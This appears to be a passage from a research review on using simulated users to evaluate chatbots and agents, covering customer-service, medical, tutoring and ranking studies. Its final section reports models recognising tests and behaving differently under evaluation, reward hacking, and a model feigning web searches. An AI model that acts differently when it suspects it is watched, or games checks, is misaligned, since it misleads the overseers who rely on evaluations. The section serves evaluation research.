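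| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.36 | 0.16 | 65 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.33 | 0.14 | 61 | 0.35 |

The first column covers all pairs in which both conversations failed, and shows how well the two match on whether the agent, the user or the environment was at fault. With three categories, a simulator whose failures were unrelated to people's would score at most about 0.33. The three simulators score between 0.33 and 0.36, so they did essentially no better than chance at reproducing who caused a failure on a given task.

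With 12 kinds of agent failure, chance would give at most about 0.08, and scores of 0.14 to 0.22 would be modestly better. But the researchers merged some kinds for this analysis. If seven remained, chance would give up to 0.14, and Gemini's score would be no better than chance. There are also few pairs, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 Mini is 0.09 to 0.21. The pairs appear to come from three runs of each simulator, so some human conversations probably count more than once.

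The TVD scores need a similar correction, because random variation makes any two samples of failures look different. According to the paper's figures, the agent was at fault in roughly 100 conversations with people and 240 with GPT-5.4 Mini over three runs. If both sets came from the same mix of a dozen kinds of failure, the TVD would still average around 0.15. GPT-5.4 Mini's 0.24 is therefore not far from what a good simulator would score, while the other two are clearly worse. The most visible distortions included how often the agent got stuck identifying the customer and how often it handed the conversation to a human unnecessarily.

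Two people attempting the same task don't always meet the same failure either. Three people attempted each task in the Prolific study, so the paper could have reported how well they agree with each other, but it doesn't. Without that comparison, we can't tell from a score of 0.16 how much of the disagreement is due to the simulator.

In the one task the paper describes in detail, a customer has ordered earbuds with the wrong water resistance and wants to exchange them for the cheapest suitable pair in the same order, which costs $232.49. The shop also sells a pair for $226.49 that isn't in the order. The participant asked for the cheapest option without mentioning the order, accepted the $226.49 pair and failed the task. GPT-5.4 Mini, playing the same customer, chose the right pair when the agent offered both, and succeeded in all three runs. The researchers picked this case because their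 method reproduced the person's mistake in one run, so the case doesn't show how often plain simulators are more careful than people. It does show one way this can happen, since the model had the instruction in its context whenever it wrote a message, while the participant left part of it out.

### The Oxford medical study

In τ-bench, the agent makes the change and a program checks the database. When people ask a chatbot for medical advice, they also have to understand the answer and decide what to do, and the conversation can fail at either step. Bean and colleagues studied this with ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Every scenario described the patient's daily life and medical history, including irrelevant details, so that participants had to work out what mattered.

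The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or the control group, and each group produced 600 of the 2,400 responses. In each response, participants first chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and then named the medical conditions behind their choice. The level of care was correct if it matched the doctors' answer, and the conditions were correct if they included at least one on the doctors' list.

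When the researchers gave the chatbots a full scenario and asked the questions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which suggests that it named one in around 45% of cases.

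### What patients left out and what they ignored

Bean and colleagues traced the poor results to two breakdowns by checking how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Chatbot | Named when given the full scenario | Mentioned in conversation with a person | In the person's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
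| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The first breakdown, between the second and third columns, is that the chatbots often lacked information they needed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

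Small omissions may affect the advice a user gets. Two participants described a terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, which told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistent advice for nearly identical messages, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important sign of bleeding around the brain. The first participant's omission may explain some of the difference in advice.

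The second breakdown is at least as large. Even when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, the person left it out of their final answer about half the time or more. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of them were correct. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they had trouble telling the good suggestions from the bad ones.

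In the 30 conversations, several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the chatbot could tell them. Two seemed to trust it as they would a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another appeared to have held back a detail to test the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots also made mistakes. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK.

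### What simulated patients did instead

Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o for the 300 simulated conversations. It received the scenario and both questions, talked to one of the three chatbots, and then answered the questions.

| | People | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | 57.3% |

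Three in five simulated patients identified a relevant condition, but only about one in three real participants who used chatbots did. The simulated patients also did better than the control group, while the real chatbot users did worse. A hospital that tested only with simulated patients would therefore overestimate how many people identify a relevant condition, and might reach the wrong conclusion about whether to offer a chatbot.

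The simulated patients seem to have largely avoided the second breakdown. They included a relevant condition in 60.7% of their answers, so they took one up at least that often when it came up in conversation. People did so at most about half the time. But GPT-4o could name a relevant condition in almost every scenario by itself, and it may have used what it knew despite being told that it had no medical knowledge. Some of its correct answers may therefore owe little to the chatbot.

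Overestimating success would matter less if the simulation at least showed which scenarios people would find difficult. To test this, the researchers fitted a line for each chatbot through the ten scenarios:

success with people = a + b × success with simulated patients.

A slope b of 1 means that a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients is also ten points easier for people, even if the averages differ. If b is 0, the simulated results give no information about which scenarios people find hard.

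| Chatbot | Slope for relevant conditions | Slope for level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 ± 0.34 | 0.33 ± 0.25 |
| Llama 3 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Command R+ | −0.01 ± 0.51 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |

For relevant conditions, the slopes are close to zero, so the simulation did not usefully predict where people would fail. With only ten scenarios per line, the margins are wide and a weak relationship is still possible, but all six ranges exclude 1. The simulation predicted people's results better for the level of care. All ten simulated patients usually gave the same result for a scenario, so the slopes mostly compare scenarios they always got right with scenarios they always got wrong. People did roughly 20 to 33 points better on the first kind.

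This uniformity also limits what a developer can learn from the failures. In a real clinic, some patients get a condition right and others get the same one wrong. A developer needs to compare the two groups to see how they differ, but in most combinations of scenario and chatbot the simulated patients were either all right or all wrong.

### How far does the medical result generalize?

The study is strong evidence about the simulator it used but weaker evidence about simulated patients in general. Bean and colleagues tried one prompt, adapted from an earlier medical benchmark, with one model, GPT-4o. They instructed it to use everyday language, keep its messages reasonably short and invent no symptoms. They didn't instruct it to forget anything, misjudge what was important or doubt the chatbot's advice, which were the habits that caused trouble with human participants. They also added this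 experiment after preregistering the human study, so they hadn't committed in advance to how they would run or analyse it.

The chatbots date from 2024 and today's are much more capable, so the exact percentages are out of date. A newer chatbot might fix much of the first breakdown by asking better questions, and it might give people fewer wrong suggestions to sort through. But a more knowledgeable chatbot doesn't necessarily get a patient to mention the right symptom or act on the right advice. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether people would benefit. The participants also weren't ill, and a later section considers whether acting a part makes people more careless.

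*Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (Liao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives a much more favourable picture of simulated patients. Its simulator, SAPS, has three parts. The first sorts each message from the tested chatbot, which plays the doctor, into one of ten categories, such as a specific question, a vague question or advice to have a test. The second looks up the matching information in the patient's record. The third writes the reply under a rule for the message's category. For example, SAPS answers a specific question with the relevant facts, but asks the doctor to be clearer if the question is vague.

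To test SAPS, the researchers had GPT-4 write conversations about 50 real hospital cases and produced 4,000 doctor's messages with reference answers that human reviewers corrected. SAPS, several simpler simulators and people acting as patients replied to these messages. The researchers scored the replies on six points, including whether the patient answered completely, volunteered too much and denied symptoms that weren't in the record. SAPS came closer to the human actors than the other simulators did, including plain GPT-4, and its scores varied less over a long conversation than the actors' did.

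These results don't contradict the Oxford study, because Liao and colleagues compared replies to set messages, which doesn't show whether a chatbot would fail in the same way with SAPS as with people. The scoring also favours patients who answer every question completely and consistently, whereas many of the Oxford participants' answers were incomplete and inconsistent. The simulator's scores were steadier than the human actors', which helps make a test repeatable but may also mean that the simulator lacks some of the variation that causes failures.

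SAPS tests part of the first breakdown, because it holds back information until the doctor asks for it. In conversations about 50 other hospital cases, even GPT-4, the best of seven chatbots at this, drew out only 38.7% of the information in the patient's record. Chatbots also generally made worse diagnoses after interviewing SAPS than when they received the whole case, a drop in the same direction as the one in Oxford. But the second breakdown can't occur in this test, because the chatbot playing the doctor gives the diagnosis and the patient never has to choose among its suggestions. A chatbot that asked all the right questions would therefore do well with SAPS even if most real patients ignored its answer.

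## Do simulated users rate and rank systems as people do?

A developer choosing between chatbots may not need to know exactly how often each one succeeds. If a simulator overestimates every chatbot's success rate by ten points, the best one still ranks first. Ranking systems is therefore easier for a simulator than predicting their success rates, as long as it is wrong about all of them in the same way.

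### When do a simulator's errors cancel?

Suppose three chatbots succeed with 70%, 60% and 50% of people, and a developer tests them with two different simulators.

| Chatbot | With people | With simulator X | Error of X | With simulator Y | Error of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | +10 | 72% | +2 |
| B | 60% | 70% | +10 | 75% | +15 |
| C | 50% | 60% | +10 | 60% | +10 |

Simulator X is wrong by ten points every time and gets the order right. Simulator Y is wrong by only nine points on average but puts B ahead of A. The difference that a simulator measures between A and B is

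(p_A + b_A) − (p_B + b_B) = (p_A − p_B) + (b_A − b_B),

where p is a chatbot's success rate with people and b is the simulator's error for that chatbot. Equal errors drop out. With simulator Y, B's extra advantage of 13 points is larger than A's real lead of ten, so the two swap places.

Front-loading could easily produce larger errors for some chatbots than for others, because it helps a chatbot that never asks Nora whether she is returning anything else but barely helps one that would have asked anyway.

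Errors also can't cancel out if each system is tested with a different simulator. The 8.9-point gap in *Lost in Simulation* was between two scores of the same agent, so two equally good agents could score that far apart if their developers used different models to play the customer.

Researchers usually measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ (unrelated to τ-bench) or Spearman's ρ. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of systems in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Simulator Y gets two of three pairs right, so its τ is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, here 0.5. Both are 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

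### SimulatorArena

*SimulatorArena* is the best-known test of simulators against human ratings. In it, 107 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, held 909 conversations with nine language models, 450 about maths problems and 459 about writing an email, blog post or story. The workers picked their own problem or topic, talked to the assistant for more than 20 minutes on average, and rated it from 1 to 10.

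The researchers then had GPT-4o play each of these people. A GPT-4o instance that took no part in the conversation rated the assistant by the criteria the workers had used. The plain simulator received only the problem or the background to the document, and reasoned briefly before each message. In the tutoring task, it wrote about 90 words per message, while people wrote 16.

Other versions also received a user profile. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the person's real conversation, noting what the person knew or wanted, how they wrote (spelling, grammar, slang), and how they interacted (message length, requests for clarification, reactions to suggestions). A profile of interaction style alone worked best for tutoring and cut the simulator's messages to about 24 words. The full profile worked best for documents. These profiles raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77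 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

However, the profiles may give the simulators an unfair advantage, because each one comes from the conversation whose rating the researchers want to reproduce. A student who spent 20 minutes with a poor tutor may look confused or impatient in the transcript, and the profile can pass that on to the simulator. A developer testing a new chatbot would have no such transcript, so the correlation might be lower in practice.

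### What does a correlation of 0.7 cover?

The researchers calculated their main correlation from the average ratings of 27 groups of conversations, one for each combination of nine assistants and three difficulty levels (or three types of document). They also report correlations across individual conversations and across assistants.

| What is being correlated | Tutoring, plain | Tutoring, with profile | Documents, plain | Documents, with profile |
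|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations (427 and 459) | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The first row shows that these simulators are poor at predicting whether a particular person was satisfied. People themselves are inconsistent, though. In 34 cases two workers had used the same assistant on the same maths problem, and in 55.9% of these their ratings differed by more than a point. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.8 points between people in the same situation, while the nine assistants' average ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.0. Someone who knew every assistant's true average, and nothing about the individual users, would therefore predict single ratings with a correlation of about

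√(1.0² ÷ (1.0² + 1.8²)) ≈ 0.49.

So a correlation of 0.36 could come entirely from distinguishing good assistants from bad ones. Averaging over 16 or 50 conversations removes most of the differences between individuals, which is why the correlations for tutoring are higher further down the table.

The last row is the relevant one for a developer choosing a system. For tutoring, the simulator with a profile ordered 31 of the 36 pairs of assistants as people did, and the plain simulator ordered 34 as people did. Profiles improved the correlation over groups but not the ranking of systems. This ranking was easy to get right, though, because the assistants' average human ratings ranged widely, from 5.6 to 8.4.

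For documents, the simulator with a profile put only 23 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the same order as people did, and chance would give 18 on average. This is fairly weak evidence against the simulator, because there may have been no real order among seven of the nine assistants. Their average human ratings were between 8.45 and 8.82, and the disagreements between workers suggest that seven equally good assistants would spread over about half a point by chance. The simulators did agree with people about the large differences. The ordinary correlation, which takes the size of the gaps into account, was 0.93 over the nine assistants, mainly because the two Phi-3 models did worst.

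The study therefore supports using a simulator to tell clearly weak assistants from strong ones, but it can't show whether a simulator can distinguish between strong ones. The researchers also ranked 18 assistants with their best simulators and put GPT-5 first. In the document task, 17 of the 18 interaction ratings lay between 8.82 and 9.10, so most of that ranking means very little.

The best simulators cost $0.09 per tutoring conversation and $0.10 per document, less than 2% of the $5.33 and $6.50 for people. Even the most expensive simulator cost less than 3%. But language models cost about $50,000 across all the experiments, while the whole human study cost about $10,000, including pilots and fees. The $50,000 covers many simulator designs and a great deal of automatic grading, so it isn't the price of one evaluation. Still, checking a simulator thoroughly may cost more than the human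 test it is meant to replace.

### Rankings against other human judgements

A simulator can score systems much as people do and still rank them differently. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* compared systems by the reward a user gets relative to the length of the conversation. Scores from a language-model simulator differed from scores with real users by an average of 0.015, compared with 0.107 for an older agenda-based simulator. The language-model simulator's rankings mostly matched those of real users when the systems shared an underlying architecture, but were less reliable for a more varied set. Systems with the same architecture probably fail in similar ways, so a simulator's errors are more likely to cancel out when they are compared.

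Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, compared prompted simulators with real users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the team works. They measured how often GPT-5 labelled the chatbot's messages as having problems, across 14 configurations. The simulators were too compliant and brought out far fewer problems than real users did, but configurations with more problems in real use tended to have more in simulation. The correlation was 0.48 with GPT-4o as the simulated user, 0.56 with Kimi K2 and 0.63 with Llama 3.3 70B. With only 14 configurations, a correlation of 0.48 could still be chance (p = 0.08), and even 0.63 leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained. The simulators therefore partly preserved the ranking of configurations, but not well enough to choose between those with similar problem rates.

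Some apparent successes have little to do with the simulated user. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked 14 conversational search systems and agreed with a ranking by NIST, the US standards institute, at τ = 0.65. NIST based its ranking on judgements of which passages are relevant, not on users' experience. A language model that judged the same passages without playing a user did about as well as one with a persona (0.79 against 0.72), so the agreement came from the grading.

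Agreement between simulators doesn't show that they rank agents as people do. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), the ranking of agents stayed the same when the researchers changed the models that simulated the user and judged the results. But the study had no human users, so it can't rule out that all the simulators favour the same kind of agent. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which replayed real users' sessions with nine agents, the best of six simulators reached only τ = 0.67 against a ranking based on real users' reactions.

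### What if a better system attracts harder requests?

A simulator could reproduce people's behaviour on every task and still give a different result from a live test. Li (2026) illustrates this in *When Both Sides Adapt* with an invented example of two models that write emails. Each model gets 100 users, who all start with a routine request. Both models write a usable email 90% of the time, but the old model's emails are mostly generic and the new model's are mostly excellent. People who get a generic email come back with another routine request, while those who get an excellent one trust the model with something harder, such as explaining a concern about their team's direction.

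| Second request | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a routine request | 80 | 10 |
| Users with a difficult request | 10 | 80 |
| Success on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Overall success | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The new model is at least as good on both kinds of request, yet it looks 11 points worse. Writing p(x) for the share of requests of type x and q(x) for the success rate on them, with 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the difference splits into two parts:

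Σ p₀(x) [q₁(x) − q₀(x)] + Σ [p₁(x) − p₀(x)] q₁(x) ≈ 4.4 − 15.6 ≈ −11.1 points.

The first part compares the models on the same requests, and the second comes from the change in what people ask. A test that gives both models the same tasks measures only the first part, while an A/B test measures the sum. Li proves that the two methods must agree on the winner if the first part is large enough compared with how far the requests shift and how unevenly the new model performs across them. The example doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice. When they do, the fixed tasks are arguably the better guide to which model is more capable. People recruited to do assigned tasks can't move on to harder requests either, so replacing a simulator with them wouldn't reveal the effect.

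### Does a language model give the same ratings as a customer?

In the Prolific study, GPT-5.1 answered the same survey as the people who had played τ-bench's customers. Zhou and colleagues found that it rated the experience much higher than those people did, and task completion slightly lower.

| Question | Number of options | GPT-5.1's average minus people's | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
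| Does the agent feel human-like? | 3 | +1.11 | 55% |
| Would you use it again? | 5 | +0.83 | 21% |
| Did it complete your task? | 5 | −0.15 | 4% |

The gap between people's and GPT-5.1's ratings of human-likeness is very large for a question whose only answers are "no", "partially" and "yes". If these count as 1, 2 and 3, people's average was at most 1.89 and GPT-5.1's was at least 2.11. People who had dealt with the agent often found it robotic when GPT-5.1 rated it natural.

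The small gap on completion is harder to interpret. The lowest option on that question is for an agent that couldn't do the task because of a policy and explained this clearly, which may be what a good agent should do. So GPT-5.1 may have classified refusals differently instead of being stricter in general.

All these ratings are of one agent, GPT-5.2, so they can't show whether GPT-5.1's higher scores would change a ranking of several agents. The ranking would stay the same if GPT-5.1 added 1.11 points to every agent's score. That is unlikely on a three-point scale, because an agent that people already rate near the top can't gain that much, and the differences between good and mediocre agents would shrink.

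A model that talks like a customer may not rate systems like one, either. Among the models in the paper's main table, Claude 3 Haiku gave the survey answers closest to people's, although its messages were among the least lifelike. Its answers scored 78.3 out of 100, while groups of people scored 97.4 against each other.

Agreement between model and human ratings also depends on the type of conversation. In *ChatChecker* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of 125 casual conversations correlated at 0.68 with human ratings. On three sets of 100 task-oriented dialogues, the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.27.

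### When the customer and the automatic check disagree

τ-bench avoids ratings altogether by checking the shop's database, but that verdict also differs from the customer's. In the Prolific study, people judged 127 of the 180 conversations that the check failed (70.6%) to be successful, and about 104 of the 315 that it passed (33%) to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The two verdicts therefore seem to conflict in 231 conversations, or 47%. If they were completely unrelated, they would conflict in about 45%.

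This disagreement between the two measures is almost invisible in the averages. If the remaining passed conversations are counted as successes, people judged about 68% of all conversations successful, close to the check's 63.6%.

The real conflict is probably smaller than 47%, because people could mark a task as prevented by a policy. Of the conversations they marked this way, 81% passed the check. Some of the 104 may therefore be correct refusals that left the customer without what they wanted, and in those cases both verdicts can be right.

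Neither a participant's judgement nor the check is a safe reference for the other. A customer can't see the database and may not notice an error until the refund arrives on the wrong card. The participant who accepted earbuds from outside the original order, for example, could easily have thought the exchange had worked. The check accepts only the ending in its answer key, and later audits found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and scoring. The check also missed most of what people cared about, since they rated passed and failed conversations almost the same on questions such as efficiency, smoothness and willingness to reuse the agent. A simulator that reproduced the check's results perfectly could therefore still rank agents differently than customers would.

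### A case where simulation held up

Simulated users did better in a test of how human-like chatbots seem. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) looked for 14 behaviours that may lead people to see a chatbot as human, such as expressing empathy, claiming a childhood or saying "I". Gemini 1.5 Pro played users who wanted friendship, life coaching, career advice or help with planning. It held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots, and three other models labelled the replies. For nine of the behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a single-question test would have missed many of them.

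The researchers then checked whether the counts matched what people perceive. They wrote one set of instructions that made Gemini 1.5 Pro show many of these behaviours and another that made it show few, and confirmed the difference with the simulated test. They randomly assigned 1,101 people from Prolific to talk to one of the two versions for 10 to 20 minutes. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people gave the first version 4.0 on average and the second 3.25. The order of the two versions was therefore the same in the simulated test and in people's ratings.

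The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen person who talked to the more human-like version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Participants also described the chatbot in their own words, and a program estimated how far each description treated it as a person. On that measure the figure was only 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance, though the difference was still statistically significant because there were so many participants.

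This validates the simulated test for a large difference that the researchers created on purpose. It doesn't establish that people would rank the four original chatbots, which had similar profiles, as the simulation did. But the results didn't depend much on the simulated user. Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the test on two chatbots with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o as the user, and on one chatbot with a user seeking emotional support and a hostile one. The frequencies of the four categories of behaviour changed, but their order did not, and relationship-building was always the most frequent.

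One likely reason for the better result is that the test measures the chatbot's own wording. The simulated user only has to keep a friendly conversation going for five turns, and the result doesn't depend on whether it withholds a detail or misunderstands an answer. In the Oxford medical study, the outcome depended on both, and simulated patients did not predict people's results well.

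## Do AI models behave differently when they can tell that the user is simulated?

Even when a simulated user writes convincing messages, the test can go wrong because the chatbot may recognise that the conversation is staged and act differently from how it would with a customer. It could notice other clues, such as an oddly convenient order history or a shop that doesn't seem to exist.

Researchers call this ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness", and it can distort results in either direction. A chatbot that thinks Nora is a test of its honesty might follow the refund policy more carefully than usual and look safer than it is. One that concludes the shop is fictional might skip the confirmation step, since nobody can lose money, and look worse than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI),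 therefore measures awareness of a simulation separately from awareness of an evaluation. In more than half of their runs, most of the models it covers considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated.

If the conversations are otherwise alike, the distortion is the product of two differences:

measured rate − real rate = (q_test − q_real) × (s_yes − s_no),

where q is the share of conversations that the model takes for a test, s_yes is how often it does something (such as breaking the refund policy) when it suspects a test, and s_no is how often it does so otherwise. Suppose a chatbot suspects a test in 90% of simulated conversations and 5% of real ones, and breaks the policy 2% of the time when suspicious and 6% otherwise. The test would show a violation rate of 2.4%, while the real rate is 5.8%. If either difference is zero, the distortion disappears. Most of the research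 measures only the first.

### How well can models recognise a test?

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and had nine leading models classify them as tests or real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools.

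Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer transcripts, 413 of tests and 333 of real use. Their 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Every model also rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those with other assistants. The models therefore respond partly to the assistant's writing, which a better simulated user can't change.

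These scores cover tests in general, and many of the test transcripts were short questions and answers, which look like an exam whether a person or a simulator is asking. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a model would spot a simulated customer.

They also show what a model can detect when asked, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what it notices unprompted. The written reasoning that many models produce before answering gives a lower limit, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a distinction between test prompts and real ones in the internal activations of all six models it examined.

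### Audits in which a model plays the user

More relevant evidence comes from alignment audits, which look for behaviour such as deceiving users or helping with harmful requests. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, an auditor model receives a short description of a scenario, then plays the user, writes the tested model's standing instructions and invents the results of that model's tool calls. A judge model scores the conversation. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions of a similar in-house audit on Claude Mythos 5.1, and the *System Card* (2026) for that model lists realism among the audit's limitations.

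To measure realism, researchers show a model one audit and one real conversation and ask which is more realistic. The audit's realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks it, and 50% would mean that the model can't tell them apart. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used the tested model itself as the judge. Ordinary Petri audits won 14% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% by Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% by GPT-5.5. *Measuring eval awareness* describes the measure as fragile and leaves open whether comparing two transcripts reflects the kind of awareness that matters most.

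The user's wording is only part of the problem. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes giving the auditor a tool that wrote user messages in the style of WildChat and testing it on five scenarios about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The win rate of the opening message rose from 23% to 47%, close to parity, but the win rate of whole conversations didn't improve.

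The judge's reasoning suggested why. It often cited stories that developed too neatly, such as one where a user in a mental health crisis seemed to test the assistant's logic step by step. It also cited sensitive or harmful subjects, and writing that stayed coherent and detailed throughout a supposed crisis. The new tool cut complaints about unrealistic user behaviour from 21% to 7% of cases, but complaints about the story and subject remained common. When the judge mistook a real conversation for an audit, it also often cited the harmful subject, but rarely a tidy story. Making the plot less tidy may therefore help testers more than adding typing errors.

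### What realism filters achieved

Some cues that a model is being tested are part of the test itself. An audit of how a model handles unusual authority has to include unusual authority, even if that looks suspicious. Other cues, such as an implausible user or contradictory tool results, are avoidable. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reduces these with a classifier that checks the auditor's next action and requests a rewrite if it seems unrealistic. Together with rewritten scenarios, the classifier reduced stated suspicion of a test by a median of 47.3% across Claude models, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone.

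Ahlqvist and colleagues spent more computing power on each message. The auditor drafted several versions, a copy of the tested model criticised them, and the version that looked most like real use went into the conversation. Win rates rose to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, 23% for Gemini, 7% for Opus 4.8 and 6% for GPT-5.5, so the two strongest models still picked out the audit more than nine times in ten.

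Giving the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments also helped, raising the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026). The audits looked for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring of a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve.

### Tests that start from real conversations

Testers can use real users' messages instead of simulating a user. OpenAI described such a method in late 2025 and has since tested it on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in the replies. To check realism, they had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as tests or real use, and had a monitor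 search its reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Real opening, new reply | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% |

By these measures, conversations with real openings were almost indistinguishable from real use. The conventional tests were easy to spot, mostly from cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Few of these tests involve anything like a simulated customer, so the 99% figures don't necessarily apply to τ-bench.

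The method also predicted behaviour after release reasonably well. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst forecast was of how often a model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product.

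A more basic limitation for customer service is that the method tests one reply, which the real user isn't there to answer. The recorded dialogues that de Vries and colleagues criticised have the same drawback. The method could show whether a chatbot asks Nora about other items, but not whether both items end up in the return.

Agents are harder to test with simulation because their tools must also return believable results. Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the tool results for internal coding tasks. A judge picked the simulated version as the real one only 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% once the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and similar records. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of such simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the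 original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so part of the gap may come from differences between Astra and those models, not from the simulation.

Privacy limits who can use the method and what it covers. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats and business accounts, removed identifying information automatically and published only aggregate figures. Outsiders can't rerun the test on the same data, so the researchers also tried WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. The typical forecast there was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 on the OpenAI data. A shop that wanted to reuse its own logs would also have to replace names and order numbers with invented ones and build a matching database, because the chatbot needs those details to find an order.

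### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The evidence is mixed, and nearly all of it concerns safety tests. The clearest sign of an effect comes from an Anthropic experiment described in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). When researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its awareness of being tested, it became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios that gave it a tempting opportunity. In those cases, the ordinary test had made the model look better behaved than it was.

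Other experiments found little effect on behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues inserted statements about being in a test into the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and the answers changed only slightly if at all. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%, meaning that their willingness to comply depended noticeably on whether they seemed to be observed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it suspected a test significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

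In one case from the Mythos 5.1 audit, a simulated user became heavily dependent on the model for emotional support over many simulated months. When a tool translated the model's activations into text, the text described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. The model still behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. It might have done the same for a real person, but a test that the model treats as graded can't establish that. Anthropic also found that an early version of the model recognized that the environment was fake and that it was being tested on whether it would refuse, but complied with the request anyway.

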